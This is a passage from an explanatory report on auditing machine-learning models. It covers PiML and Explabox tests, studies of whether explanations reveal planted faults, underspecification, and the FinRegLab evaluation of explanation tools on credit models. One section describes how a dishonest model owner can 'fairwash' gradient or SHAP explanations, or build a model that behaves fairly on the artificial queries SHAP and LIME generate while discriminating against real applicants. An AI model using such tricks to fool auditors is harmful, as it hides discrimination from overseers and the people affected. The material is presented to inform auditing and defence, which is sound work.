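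These demonstrations use only ten sentences for the positive template and two for the negative one. If a classifier passes all n sentences drawn at random from a template, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten sentences and 78% for two. To get the limit below 1%, the tester needs about 300 sentences, which takes almost no effort because the software generates them.

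Even 300 successes only show that the classifier is stable for sentences like those in the template. The police can't infer from them how it will handle reports in new slang, machine-translated reports, or a type of fraud that nobody had thought of when the templates were written. Explabox also tests the classifier on random strings of emojis, Cyrillic letters and other characters that most testers would not type. But a random string has no correct label, so this test is useful for finding crashes rather than wrong predictions.

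### PiML's weak-spot search

*PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents PiML as a tool for banks, which routinely validate their models. PiML can train interpretable models and test any model that predicts a number or a yes-or-no outcome. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) places PiML's tests within outcome analysis, the part of validation that compares predictions with what happened. Zhang worked at the US bank Wells Fargo at the time.

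PiML's weak-spot search, like Microsoft's error tree, looks for slices of the data where the model does badly. The user picks one or two features, and PiML divides the cases into ranges of those features, ten per feature by default, and calculates the model's performance in each range. According to PiML's *WeakSpot*, a range is weak if it contains at least 20 cases and its accuracy is below the overall accuracy divided by 1.1.

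The guide's example is a model that predicts credit card defaults in Taiwan with an accuracy of about 82%, so the cut-off is about 75%. A search on the latest repayment status alone finds one weak region. Adding the previous month's status finds five, one of which contains 191 test cases. The search uses at most two features, so it could miss a weakness that involves three.

PiML's default settings need care because they can miss weak regions and flag others by chance. Dividing overall accuracy by 1.1 gives a much looser test for some models than for others. In the Taiwan example, a region counts as weak once its error rate reaches about 1.4 times the average (25.5% against 18%). For a model that is 99% accurate, the cut-off is 90%, so a region can have nearly ten times the average error rate without appearing in the results. The minimum region size of 20 cases is also low. Even if the Taiwan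 model were as accurate in a region of that size as it is overall, the region would still look weak about 14% of the time. The guide's own example raises the minimum to 100. PiML also searches the training data by default, and a model that has partly memorised its training cases will look better there than it is.

In *Trees Are Kernels*, Sudjianto suggests handling a weak region by warning the model's users, collecting more data there, or adding a specialist model for those cases. A business owner could also leave the decisions in that region to people.

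### Reliability: how wide the error margins are

PiML's reliability test estimates how far off a prediction is likely to be. For models that predict a number, it uses split conformal prediction, which sets aside some labelled cases, called calibration cases, and measures the model's error on each. The simplest version of this method uses one of those errors as the margin around every prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 40 bicycle rentals, a prediction of 200 rentals gets an interval from 160 to 240. PiML's intervals vary in width, so the user can see which predictions are least certain.

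In PiML's *Reliability*, a model of bicycle rentals has a coverage of 90.14%, the share of true values that fell inside their prediction intervals. The intervals have an average width of 0.2231 on a rescaled count of rentals. Coverage is a weak measure of the model's quality, because the method produces about 90% for any model as long as new cases resemble the calibration cases. A bad model gets wider intervals, so the width is the number to compare between models.

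The 90% is also an average. Suppose the intervals contain the true value for 95% of 900 ordinary customers and for 45% of 100 unusual ones. Overall coverage is then 90% (855 + 45 = 900 out of 1,000), even though the intervals miss the true value for most of the unusual customers.

For yes-or-no predictions, which most credit decisions need, PiML's *Comparison for Classification* gives a much simpler formula for the width: √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability. A predicted default risk of 50% gives a width of 0.5, and a risk of 1% gives about 0.1. The formula doesn't use the true outcomes, so if the model gives a group of borrowers a 1% risk and 20% of them default, its predictions for them will still look very certain. PiML's reliability diagram, which plots predicted probabilities against observed rates, is the better check here.

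### Robustness: adding noise to the inputs

In the robustness test, PiML adds random noise to the features and recalculates the model's performance. It does this ten times at each noise level and plots the scores against the noise level. By default, the noise added to a numerical feature has a standard deviation λ times the feature's own. If incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000 and λ is 0.1, about two thirds of the changes to income are smaller than €2,000.

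This works badly for features that are whole numbers or have a few very large values, so PiML's *Robustness* offers an alternative that shifts each case's rank instead of its value. In the guide's example of ten cases with values from 1 to 50, moving a case up by about a tenth of the ranking changes its value from 3 to 40. Most people would consider that a large change if the feature were a debt in thousands.

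For categorical features, PiML selects some cases at random and draws a new category for each, in proportion to how common the categories are. In the guide's example, the categories have shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, and PiML selects 30% of the cases. About a third of the draws return the category the case already had, so only about 20% of the cases change. This matters when comparing noise levels across different features.

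The comparison can still be informative. In PiML's example, three models of the Taiwan data have similar accuracy, but the one that ranks borrowers slightly better than the others on clean data does worst under noise. A team that looked only at the test scores would have had no reason to avoid that model.

PiML's robustness test assumes that the true outcome stays the same when noise changes the inputs. That is reasonable if an applicant has misstated her income by €2,000. But if her income has really fallen by €2,000, she may be more likely to default, and a good model ought to change its prediction. The test therefore measures how well the model performs when the data contain errors, and a flat curve is not evidence that it would perform well if people's incomes fell.

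The user also chooses which features to alter. One PiML example adds noise only to three monthly bill amounts. PiML's guide says that altering fewer features should reduce the loss of performance. A team under pressure to pass can therefore get a flatter curve by leaving out the features the model depends on most. The guide describes a robust model as one with minimal loss but gives no threshold for acceptable loss.

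### Resilience: picking out the difficult cases

The resilience test is meant to show how a model would perform if the mix of cases changed. PiML leaves the cases as they are and selects a difficult part of the test data, in one of four ways described in PiML's *Resilience*:

- It takes the cases with the largest prediction errors (the default).
- It trains separate models to identify cases that are hard to predict, and takes those.
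- It takes the cases furthest from the average of the training data.
- It groups similar cases into clusters and takes the cluster where the model does worst.

PiML then plots the model's performance on the selected cases, usually for shares from the worst 10% up to the whole test set.

With the default selection and accuracy as the metric, this plot adds no information beyond the model's overall accuracy. A model with 82% accuracy is wrong on 18% of the cases, and these are the cases with the largest errors (assuming the usual threshold of 50%). Its accuracy is therefore zero on the worst 10% of cases and 40% on the worst 30%, where 12 of every 30 cases are right. Every model with 82% accuracy gets the same curve. The guide also says that the curve falls as the share of cases grows, but it rises.

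Using separate models to select the difficult cases is more useful, because every audited model is then tested on the same ones. On the Taiwan data, the audited model's accuracy is only about 50% when the selection covers less than the hardest 40% of cases. If a bank's new customers were more like these cases, the model would be of little use for them.

PiML also ranks features by how differently they are distributed among the selected cases and the rest. One available measure is the population stability index, which adds up (a − b) × ln(a / b) over the ranges of a feature, where a and b are the shares of the two sets of cases that fall in each range. If half of the difficult cases had a late payment and only 20% of the others did, the index would be 0.42. In the Taiwan example, the latest repayment status ranks first, at about 0.55. The bank could therefore monitor repayment status after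 release, since the model may get worse if the number of late payers rises.

All of these tests reuse old cases with their recorded outcomes. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) note that testing a model's robustness to a new setting typically takes several independent datasets, which are often too expensive to collect. Their method, like PiML's, searches the existing test data for conditions under which the model does badly. Such a search can show what would happen if the bank had more late payers like those in its data, but not how a recession would change the default rate among borrowers with the same records. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend also testing models on different time periods and under simulated downturns. That requires data from a bad period, or assumptions about what one would look like.

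### Use in release decisions

There seems to be no published case of an organisation releasing, repairing or rejecting a particular model because of a result from Explabox or PiML. Robeer and colleagues thank police staff for using Explabox, and an earlier paper, *The Explabox* (2024), describes it as a toolkit "developed and used" at the police. Neither paper names a model that the police audited or reports what the tests found. Sudjianto and colleagues write that multiple financial institutions have adopted PiML since its launch in May 2022, but they don't name the institutions or describe any decisions. Police forces and banks have good reasons to keep internal audits private, so the tests may well have kept bad models from being released without outsiders knowing.

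Banks that adopted PiML now have to decide whether to replace it. The latest version listed in piwheels' *PiML* dates from March 2024. A year later, Sudjianto announced a successor called MoDeVa on the project's page, SelfExplainML's *PiML Toolbox*. MoDeVa is proprietary but has a free tier for developers.

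## Experiments on whether people find faults with these tools

To learn how often an audit misses a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Several groups have built such models, shown people the kinds of output toolkits produce, and counted how often they reached the right conclusion. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used photographs or X-rays rather than loan applications. They are still relevant because current toolkits rely on SHAP and on automatic searches for slices of data where a model performs poorly.

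### A planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in a model that tells birds from dogs. For the first fault, they put every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds. Given pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, it still sorted 97% of them correctly. When a feature goes with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, the link between them is called a spurious correlation, or shortcut. Held-out data from the same source don't expose the shortcut, because it works there too.

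Feature attribution gives each pixel in a picture a number, and software draws the numbers as a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 attribution methods, including SHAP, with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on a similarity scale where unrelated maps score about 0 and identical maps score 1. The other two scored below 0.08, though all 15 did well on a looser version of the comparison. Anyone who knew to look at the background could therefore have seen the shortcut in most of the maps.

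The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map for the same picture when correctly labelled. The two looked alike under every method, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods' maps hardly changed even when the researchers replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers.

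In the second half of the study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells models for recognising animals. They saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heat maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend selling the model. These are the median ratings for three attribution methods:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
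|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The study concludes that people fail to identify defective models from attributions, though the ratings for the shortcut look slightly better than this suggests. With two of the three methods, the median rating fell from 4 to 2, and most participants reported that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. That gives an engineer good reason to look further, but some participants still recommended the model, so the maps were not a reliable basis for deciding whether to sell it.

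The researchers note that participants may have fallen back on the predictions because the task was to recognise dogs, which most people know something about. A loan officer can't tell from an application whether the applicant will repay, so an auditor of a credit model would have only the attributions and statistics to go on.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

Auditors rarely know in advance which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the shortcut is unknown. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then added the same signal to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model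 as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures moved into the class trained with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers gave a faulty model pictures that contained it, but they also highlighted it for sound models. For the dog pictures, the simplest method's map had a similarity of 0.71 to a map of the tag alone when the model relied on the tag, and 0.76 when the model ignored it. An auditor who saw the second map might well have reported a fault that wasn't there. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

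The study then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier should go into use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw heat maps, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or scores for how much the predictions depended on a concept such as stripes. The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

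| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating only to 3, the middle of the scale. The influential training pictures also lowered the sound model's median to 3, so they seem to have made people more doubtful without making them more accurate. With a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject the faulty model. But somebody has to name a concept before the software can score it, so this method is much better for testing a suspicion than for raising one.

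*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. It also proposes a way to score methods on this task. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that results from current tests might not transfer to real debugging. Planted faults are limited evidence because they can be unusually obvious. A hospital tag pasted onto an X-ray, for example, is probably easier to spot than most accidental faults.

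These results are a reason to write down suspected shortcuts and test each one directly. A lender that suspects its model relies on the branch where customers applied can change the branch in old applications and count how many decisions change. Explabox's templates allow much the same test on text.

### How Domino groups errors

Automatic searches for weak slices should help with faults that nobody has thought of. Microsoft's error tree searches the columns of a table, which a folder of X-rays doesn't have. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest drains doctors use to treat them. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and the hospital's data may not record who has one.

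Their method, Domino, first uses a separate model, trained on pictures with captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings. Domino then looks for groups of pictures that have similar embeddings z, the same true label y and the same prediction ŷ. For each picture and each group j, it multiplies

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

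and adds up the products over all groups. It adjusts the groups until the whole set of pictures is as probable as possible. The user chooses γ. If γ is zero, the groups depend only on what the pictures look like, and errors play no part. If γ is very large, Domino puts all the false negatives together whatever they show. In between, it can find a group such as collapsed lungs without drains that the model labels healthy.

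Domino can also name the groups, because it embeds captions and pictures in the same space. It averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the class and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a model did badly on a slice they had chosen. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some arose from a correlation like the one with chest drains. Domino found 36% of the slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, the first name it produced was correct in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

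On the correlation slices in photographs, a baseline that only sorts cases into the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino's grouping step. This makes sense, because if a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, nearly all its false negatives will be patients without drains. Data scientists can therefore learn something by looking through the false negatives and false positives separately before running a more elaborate tool.

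A pass from a tool that misses 64% of planted slices is weak evidence for approving a model. In the invented audit described earlier, a pass lowered the risk of a serious fault from 20% to 10%. If that audit caught 36% of the faults instead of 60%, a pass would lower the risk only to 15%. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security.

### What people conclude from a slice

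Even a correct slice is useful only if somebody works out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The students looked at sets of 20 photographs that all contained the same object, such as a giraffe or a train. Red borders marked the photographs in which the model had failed to detect it. Each set came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot or from a random draw of the model's errors, and the students didn't know which. For each set, they described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. For example, all three students who saw one set thought the model did badly on pictures of broccoli on pizza.

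The researchers then checked whether the students were right, a step that earlier studies had mostly skipped. For each of the 180 hypotheses, they looked for up to 40 pictures that matched the description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model was more than 20 percentage points less accurate on those pictures than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to judge 136 hypotheses.

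| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Pictures out of 20 that fitted the description, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Domino's result is good evidence that a tool can help people find real faults. The check may be slightly biased toward Domino, because the researchers found matching pictures with CLIP, the same model trained on captioned pictures that Domino uses for photographs.

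About one in four of the hypotheses from Domino was wrong, however, and the students had no good way of telling which. Descriptions that fitted nearly all the pictures in a set were no more reliable. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all the hypotheses from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the tools select for errors. If a tool showed twenty undetected giraffes standing behind trees, trees would look like the problem, even if the model had detected hundreds of other giraffes behind trees and the tool had left them out.

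The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets from the two tools. If a company asks only one data scientist to describe such a set, what the company does next may depend on whom it asked. Checking the data scientist's hypothesis on a few dozen labelled cases usually costs much less than collecting training data for a problem that doesn't exist.

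### Equal scores, different models

Explanations and slice searches normally examine one trained model, but another run of the same training code might have produced a model with different faults. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers on the same data, changing only the seed for the random choices made during training. The classifiers' accuracy on held-out pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the original pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

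Underspecification is their name for the cause: many different models fit the data equally well, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D,

where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, it is also 0.2. Both models fit the early weeks, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second about 5%.

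The same thing can happen in linear models, which many credit scorecards resemble. In one of the study's examples, D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which are nearly interchangeable as predictors. They trained 1,000 models, each with a different choice among these variants. The models did about equally well on new people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data. Their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and the correlation between a model's performance in the two populations was only 0.135. A lender choosing among several overlapping measures of debt could have the same problem when it enters a new market.

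Group comparisons can also depend on the random seed. Ten classifiers of skin conditions, which differed only in their random starting values, varied more on 798 pictures of one skin type than on the test pictures as a whole. The variation on that skin type was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03, in a test the researchers call exploratory). In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT identified whom a pronoun referred to, all with an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between a version's association of occupations with gender and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

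One model could therefore pass a fairness check that a retrained version would fail. An organisation that retrains a model every month should repeat the audit every month, even if the code and the overall accuracy stay the same. It can also use the variation by training ten models, running the stress tests on all of them and keeping the best. It would then need to test the chosen model on new cases, because the highest of ten scores usually overstates how well that model performs.

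### Explanations that hide what a model uses

In theory, an explanation can settle at least one narrow question, which is whether a model uses a particular feature. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who can query a model but can't look inside it. For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough if it is the nearest case that gets the opposite decision, because the shortest route to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight.

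Suppose a model gives income a weight of 0.6, debt a weight of −0.8 and postcode a weight of zero, with all three on comparable scales, and an applicant falls one point short of approval. At the nearest point on the approval boundary, income is 0.6 higher, debt is 0.8 lower and the postcode is the same, which proves that the model doesn't use postcode. Without explanations, the auditor would have to compare pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If postcode changed the decision in 1% of such pairs, she would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one where the decision changed.

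Real audits are harder because few modern models are linear, and a counterfactual tool such as DiCE doesn't necessarily return the nearest case. A model that ignores postcode may also use other features that stand in for it. Yadav and colleagues report more modest gains for other models and explanations. For example, an auditor who is shown the path each case takes through a decision tree may still need as many queries as the tree has nodes, though usually far fewer.

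Their proofs also assume that the model's owner answers truthfully. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show what a dishonest owner could do. In their example, a bank's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, with men coded as 1 and women as −1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is therefore zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times that zero to the score without changing any decision. For a woman with an income of 1 in the model's units, the sums are:

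| Feature | Her value | Original weight | Contribution | New weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −400 |
| Score | | | −0.8 | | −0.8 |

The bar for gender would be too small to see on a chart of the new contributions. SHAP would mislead an auditor in the same way if it varied income and tax independently, as common approximations do. Because income and tax depend on each other, an auditor could still detect the trick by adding their contributions. The sum is 0.1, so gender is again the largest factor.

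Anders and colleagues prove a general version for three explanation methods closely related to the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. For any classifier, there is another that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but has almost any explanation its owner wants. The average squared difference from the desired explanation is at most d/D, where D is the number of inputs and d is the number of independent directions in which real data vary. For a photograph with thousands of pixels, d/D can be tiny. For a credit model with 20 largely independent features, it is close to 1, so the bound is weak. A redundant column such as tax still makes this manipulation easy.

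The manipulation doesn't change the decisions. An auditor who compares approval rates for men and women, or changes an applicant's gender and reruns the model, therefore gets the same alarming result from both versions of the bank's model. This is a strong reason to test for discrimination with outputs, and to use explanations afterwards to look for the cause.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a recent survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), overstates the theorem. It says Anders and colleagues proved that no axiomatic explanation method, meaning one that meets formal requirements as SHAP does, can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem covers three particular methods and doesn't concern axioms. It also shows only that a deceptive model exists, not that ordinary training produces one. The original paper proposes a repair, which keeps only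 the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary, and reports that this makes manipulation much harder. Popoola and Sheppard argue separately that explanations computed after training can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about cause and effect. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it, so it needs a separate proof.

SHAP is open to a different attack, which Slack and colleagues published in 2020. SHAP runs the model on artificial cases, and so does LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. An owner can build a model that detects artificial cases and treats them fairly while it discriminates against real people. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The danger is greatest when a vendor supplies both the model and its explanations, since the buyer may have no other way to see how the model works.

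### What practitioners do with the tools

People can also misread explanations that aren't designed to mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and InterpretML, and surveyed 197 data scientists. InterpretML is the package that supplies explanations in Microsoft's dashboard. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A business owner who receives the same charts in a report is unlikely to understand them better than people who build models for a living.

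Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied auditing as a whole in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. They catalogued 390 audit tools and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms and universities. They recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals. Twenty-two interviews were with people in North America and five were with people in Europe, so the results may not describe auditors elsewhere.

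The catalogue contains many tools for evaluating models and managing standards, but only 45 for discovering which harms to look for. Tools for communicating results or pressing for changes are also much less common. Practitioners often adapted existing software or wrote their own, and they struggled to get good data that nobody had tampered with. In an earlier survey of 152 auditors, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, 62% used existing tools, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Two audits can therefore use the same software and still differ in the groups they compare, the faults they look for and the results they count as a failure.

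Tools often come with little evidence that they work. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, a broader category that also includes questionnaires and guides. Most were for designers and developers, and comparatively few were for the leaders who approve projects. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any sign that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. Even that figure is generous, because the reviewers counted hypothetical case studies, such as a description of an imaginary company using the tool, as well as experiments and pilots.

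## Diagnostic tools tested on credit models

Researchers can check a tool's explanation of a model against a fault they planted in it. The right explanation of a lender's model is unknown, so tools for credit need a different kind of test. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues designed such tests and ran them on models trained on real credit records. Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford did the study with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that researches financial technology. They published a first version in April 2022 and an expanded one in July 2023, when they knew of no other independent public evaluation of these tools in consumer lending.

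Seven vendors took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also tested open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy falls. Vendors could skip tasks, and the researchers identified them only by code names that changed between parts of the study. Lenders can therefore use the results to compare methods, but not to choose a vendor's product. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the work.

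### The data and the models

The data came from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus. The researchers sampled people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and used 652 features from their credit records, such as balances, missed payments and length of credit history. The label was whether, within 24 months of opening a card, the person went bankrupt or had a severe delinquency or charge-off on any card, which happened to about 15% of them.

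The training data had no outcome for 45% of the people in it, because lenders had refused them a card. The vendors dropped these people when they trained their own models, so those models learned only from applicants whom earlier lenders had accepted. Credit records don't include race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They compared Black and Hispanic applicants, as a single minority group, with non-Hispanic white applicants.

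They built four models, and four of the vendors supplied six more. AUC, the accuracy measure in the table, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Features | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
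| XGBoost (many small decision trees added together) | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 |
| Six vendor models | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 | 0.68 to 0.73 |

The impact ratios are for approval thresholds that give each model a predicted default rate of 5% among the people it approves. Only the large neural network passes the four-fifths rule, but it also has the loosest threshold, approving anyone with a predicted risk below 25%, compared with 20% for XGBoost. The other models would also reach a ratio of 0.8 with thresholds of 30 to 40%. The gap between the groups' average predicted risks, divided by the standard deviation of the predictions, doesn't depend on a threshold and is almost the same for the large neural network (0.55) and XGBoost (0.57).

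A real lender would have spent months revising these unfinished models, and Blattner and colleagues expect them to show larger disparities than the models lenders use.

### Reasons for refusing an applicant

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and the regulations discourage giving more than four. The researchers took 3,000 applicants with an XGBoost-predicted default risk above 10%, treated them as refused, and used each tool to estimate which four features contributed most to each refusal.

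They had two ways to check whether the reasons were faithful to the model. They could find another applicant with nearly the same values on those four features. If the features explain the refusal, the model should refuse this person too. They could also improve the four features in the refused applicant's record and measure how far the predicted risk fell.

| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants approved: complex models | Similar applicants approved: logistic regression | Change in predicted risk: complex models | Change in predicted risk: logistic regression |
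|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

The SHAP tools in the table picked the features that raised the predicted risk most. Other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so they could list a feature that helped an applicant as a reason for refusing her. With those tools, the complex models approved 15 to 24% of the similar applicants. Two lenders could both truthfully say they use SHAP but give applicants reasons of very different quality.

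LIME's explanations are linear, which may be why it did well on the logistic regression and hardly better than chance on the complex models. The comparison with similar applicants is the weaker of the two checks, because a tool that always listed the features most closely associated with default would do well on it even if the model ignored those features. The other check, which changes the features themselves, guards against this. The better SHAP tools did well on both checks.

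Even good tools often gave different reasons for the same applicant and model. Two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 of their four reasons for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. Some of these differences are harmless, since one tool may list 30-day mortgage delinquencies where another lists 60-day ones. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 broader types, agreement on the complex models rose to 2.25 out of four. Changing the model affected the reasons more than changing the tool did. Only 30% of the reasons the better SHAP tools gave for XGBoost matched those they gave for the large neural network, although the two models are about equally accurate.

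The vendors also proposed changes meant to get each applicant approved within a year. For XGBoost, the most successful tool's changes got 98% of applicants approved, but averaged 235 per person. The least successful tool proposed four changes and got 7% approved. On the logistic regression, one tool got everybody approved with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were outside the range observed in a year of real credit records. Some of the 3,000 applicants were far from the threshold, so nobody could have found them an easy route to approval. Still, a letter can accurately state why a model refused somebody without helping that person get approved next time.

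### Finding what drives a group disparity

For each model, the tools also had to identify the ten features that contributed most to the gap between minority and white applicants. To check a feature, the researchers reweighted the test data so that the feature had the same distribution in both groups, then recalculated the impact ratio. For XGBoost, equalising one of the identified features raised the ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Equalising the top three raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for random features.

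The tools' success depended on whether they considered both how much the model relied on a feature and how closely the feature was associated with race. Tools that measured reliance with SHAP beat choosing features at random in 98% of the single-feature comparisons, and those that used LIME or permutation importance did so in 88%. Tools that ignored reliance beat random choice in only 19%, so a lender would have done better choosing at random. Two of these tools used a version of a method common among lenders, which removes or alters one feature at a time and recalculates the disparity. They altered only the cases outside the middle half of the feature's range, so a more thorough removal might do better.

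The tools again disagreed considerably. On the complex models, the three best tools shared an average of 5.7 of their ten features, but the six SHAP tools shared only 2.1.

In a harder test, the researchers changed only the ten features, all in the direction that should help minority applicants. On the logistic regression, this nearly closed the gap in average predicted risk, from 0.57 standard deviations to 0.05. On XGBoost, the gap shrank only to 0.51, and the impact ratio at a 10% threshold worsened from 0.63 to 0.51. Blattner and colleagues write in their summary that such changes "sizably" reduce disparities, which is true of the simple models but not of XGBoost. They say the likely reason is that raising a feature in a complex model can lower the predicted risk for some applicants and increase it for others, so no single direction helps everyone.

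### Why removing the blamed features does little

A lender that removes the features driving a disparity can run into problems, as an invented example shows. A risk score has two features, late card payments and late payments on all accounts, and adds half a point for each point of either. Minority applicants average one point more on each feature, so their average score is one point higher. An attribution tool correctly assigns half of this gap to each feature.

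The lender removes late card payments and retrains the model. Late card payments are closely correlated with the remaining measure, and an extra point on one usually goes with about 0.9 on the other. Because the model is retrained only for accuracy, the weight on the remaining measure rises from 0.5 to about 0.95 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), which makes up for as much of the lost information as possible. The gap in scores is now about 0.95, compared with the 0.5 suggested by the attribution.

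Removing late card payments from the model takes away only the part of that feature that the other measure can't reproduce. That part may help predict default, but it differs between the groups by only about 0.1 points (1 − 0.9). Removing the feature can therefore reduce accuracy while preserving nearly all of the disparity.

Late card payments would nevertheless pass the reweighting test easily, because reweighting, unlike removal, also changes everything correlated with the feature. Giving both groups the same distribution of late card payments also brings their late payments on other accounts to within about 0.1 points of each other, so the gap in scores falls to about 0.05.

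A model with 652 features has many more substitutes for any feature that is removed. Two vendors recommended removing the features that their tools had identified as sources of the disparity. For XGBoost, the better proposal reduced the disparity but also greatly reduced accuracy, and the worse one reduced accuracy without reducing the disparity. Removal sometimes helped the logistic regression, but for that model the researchers had let the software select replacement features. A proposal to reweight the training data with only four different weights had almost no effect.

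### Automated searches for alternatives

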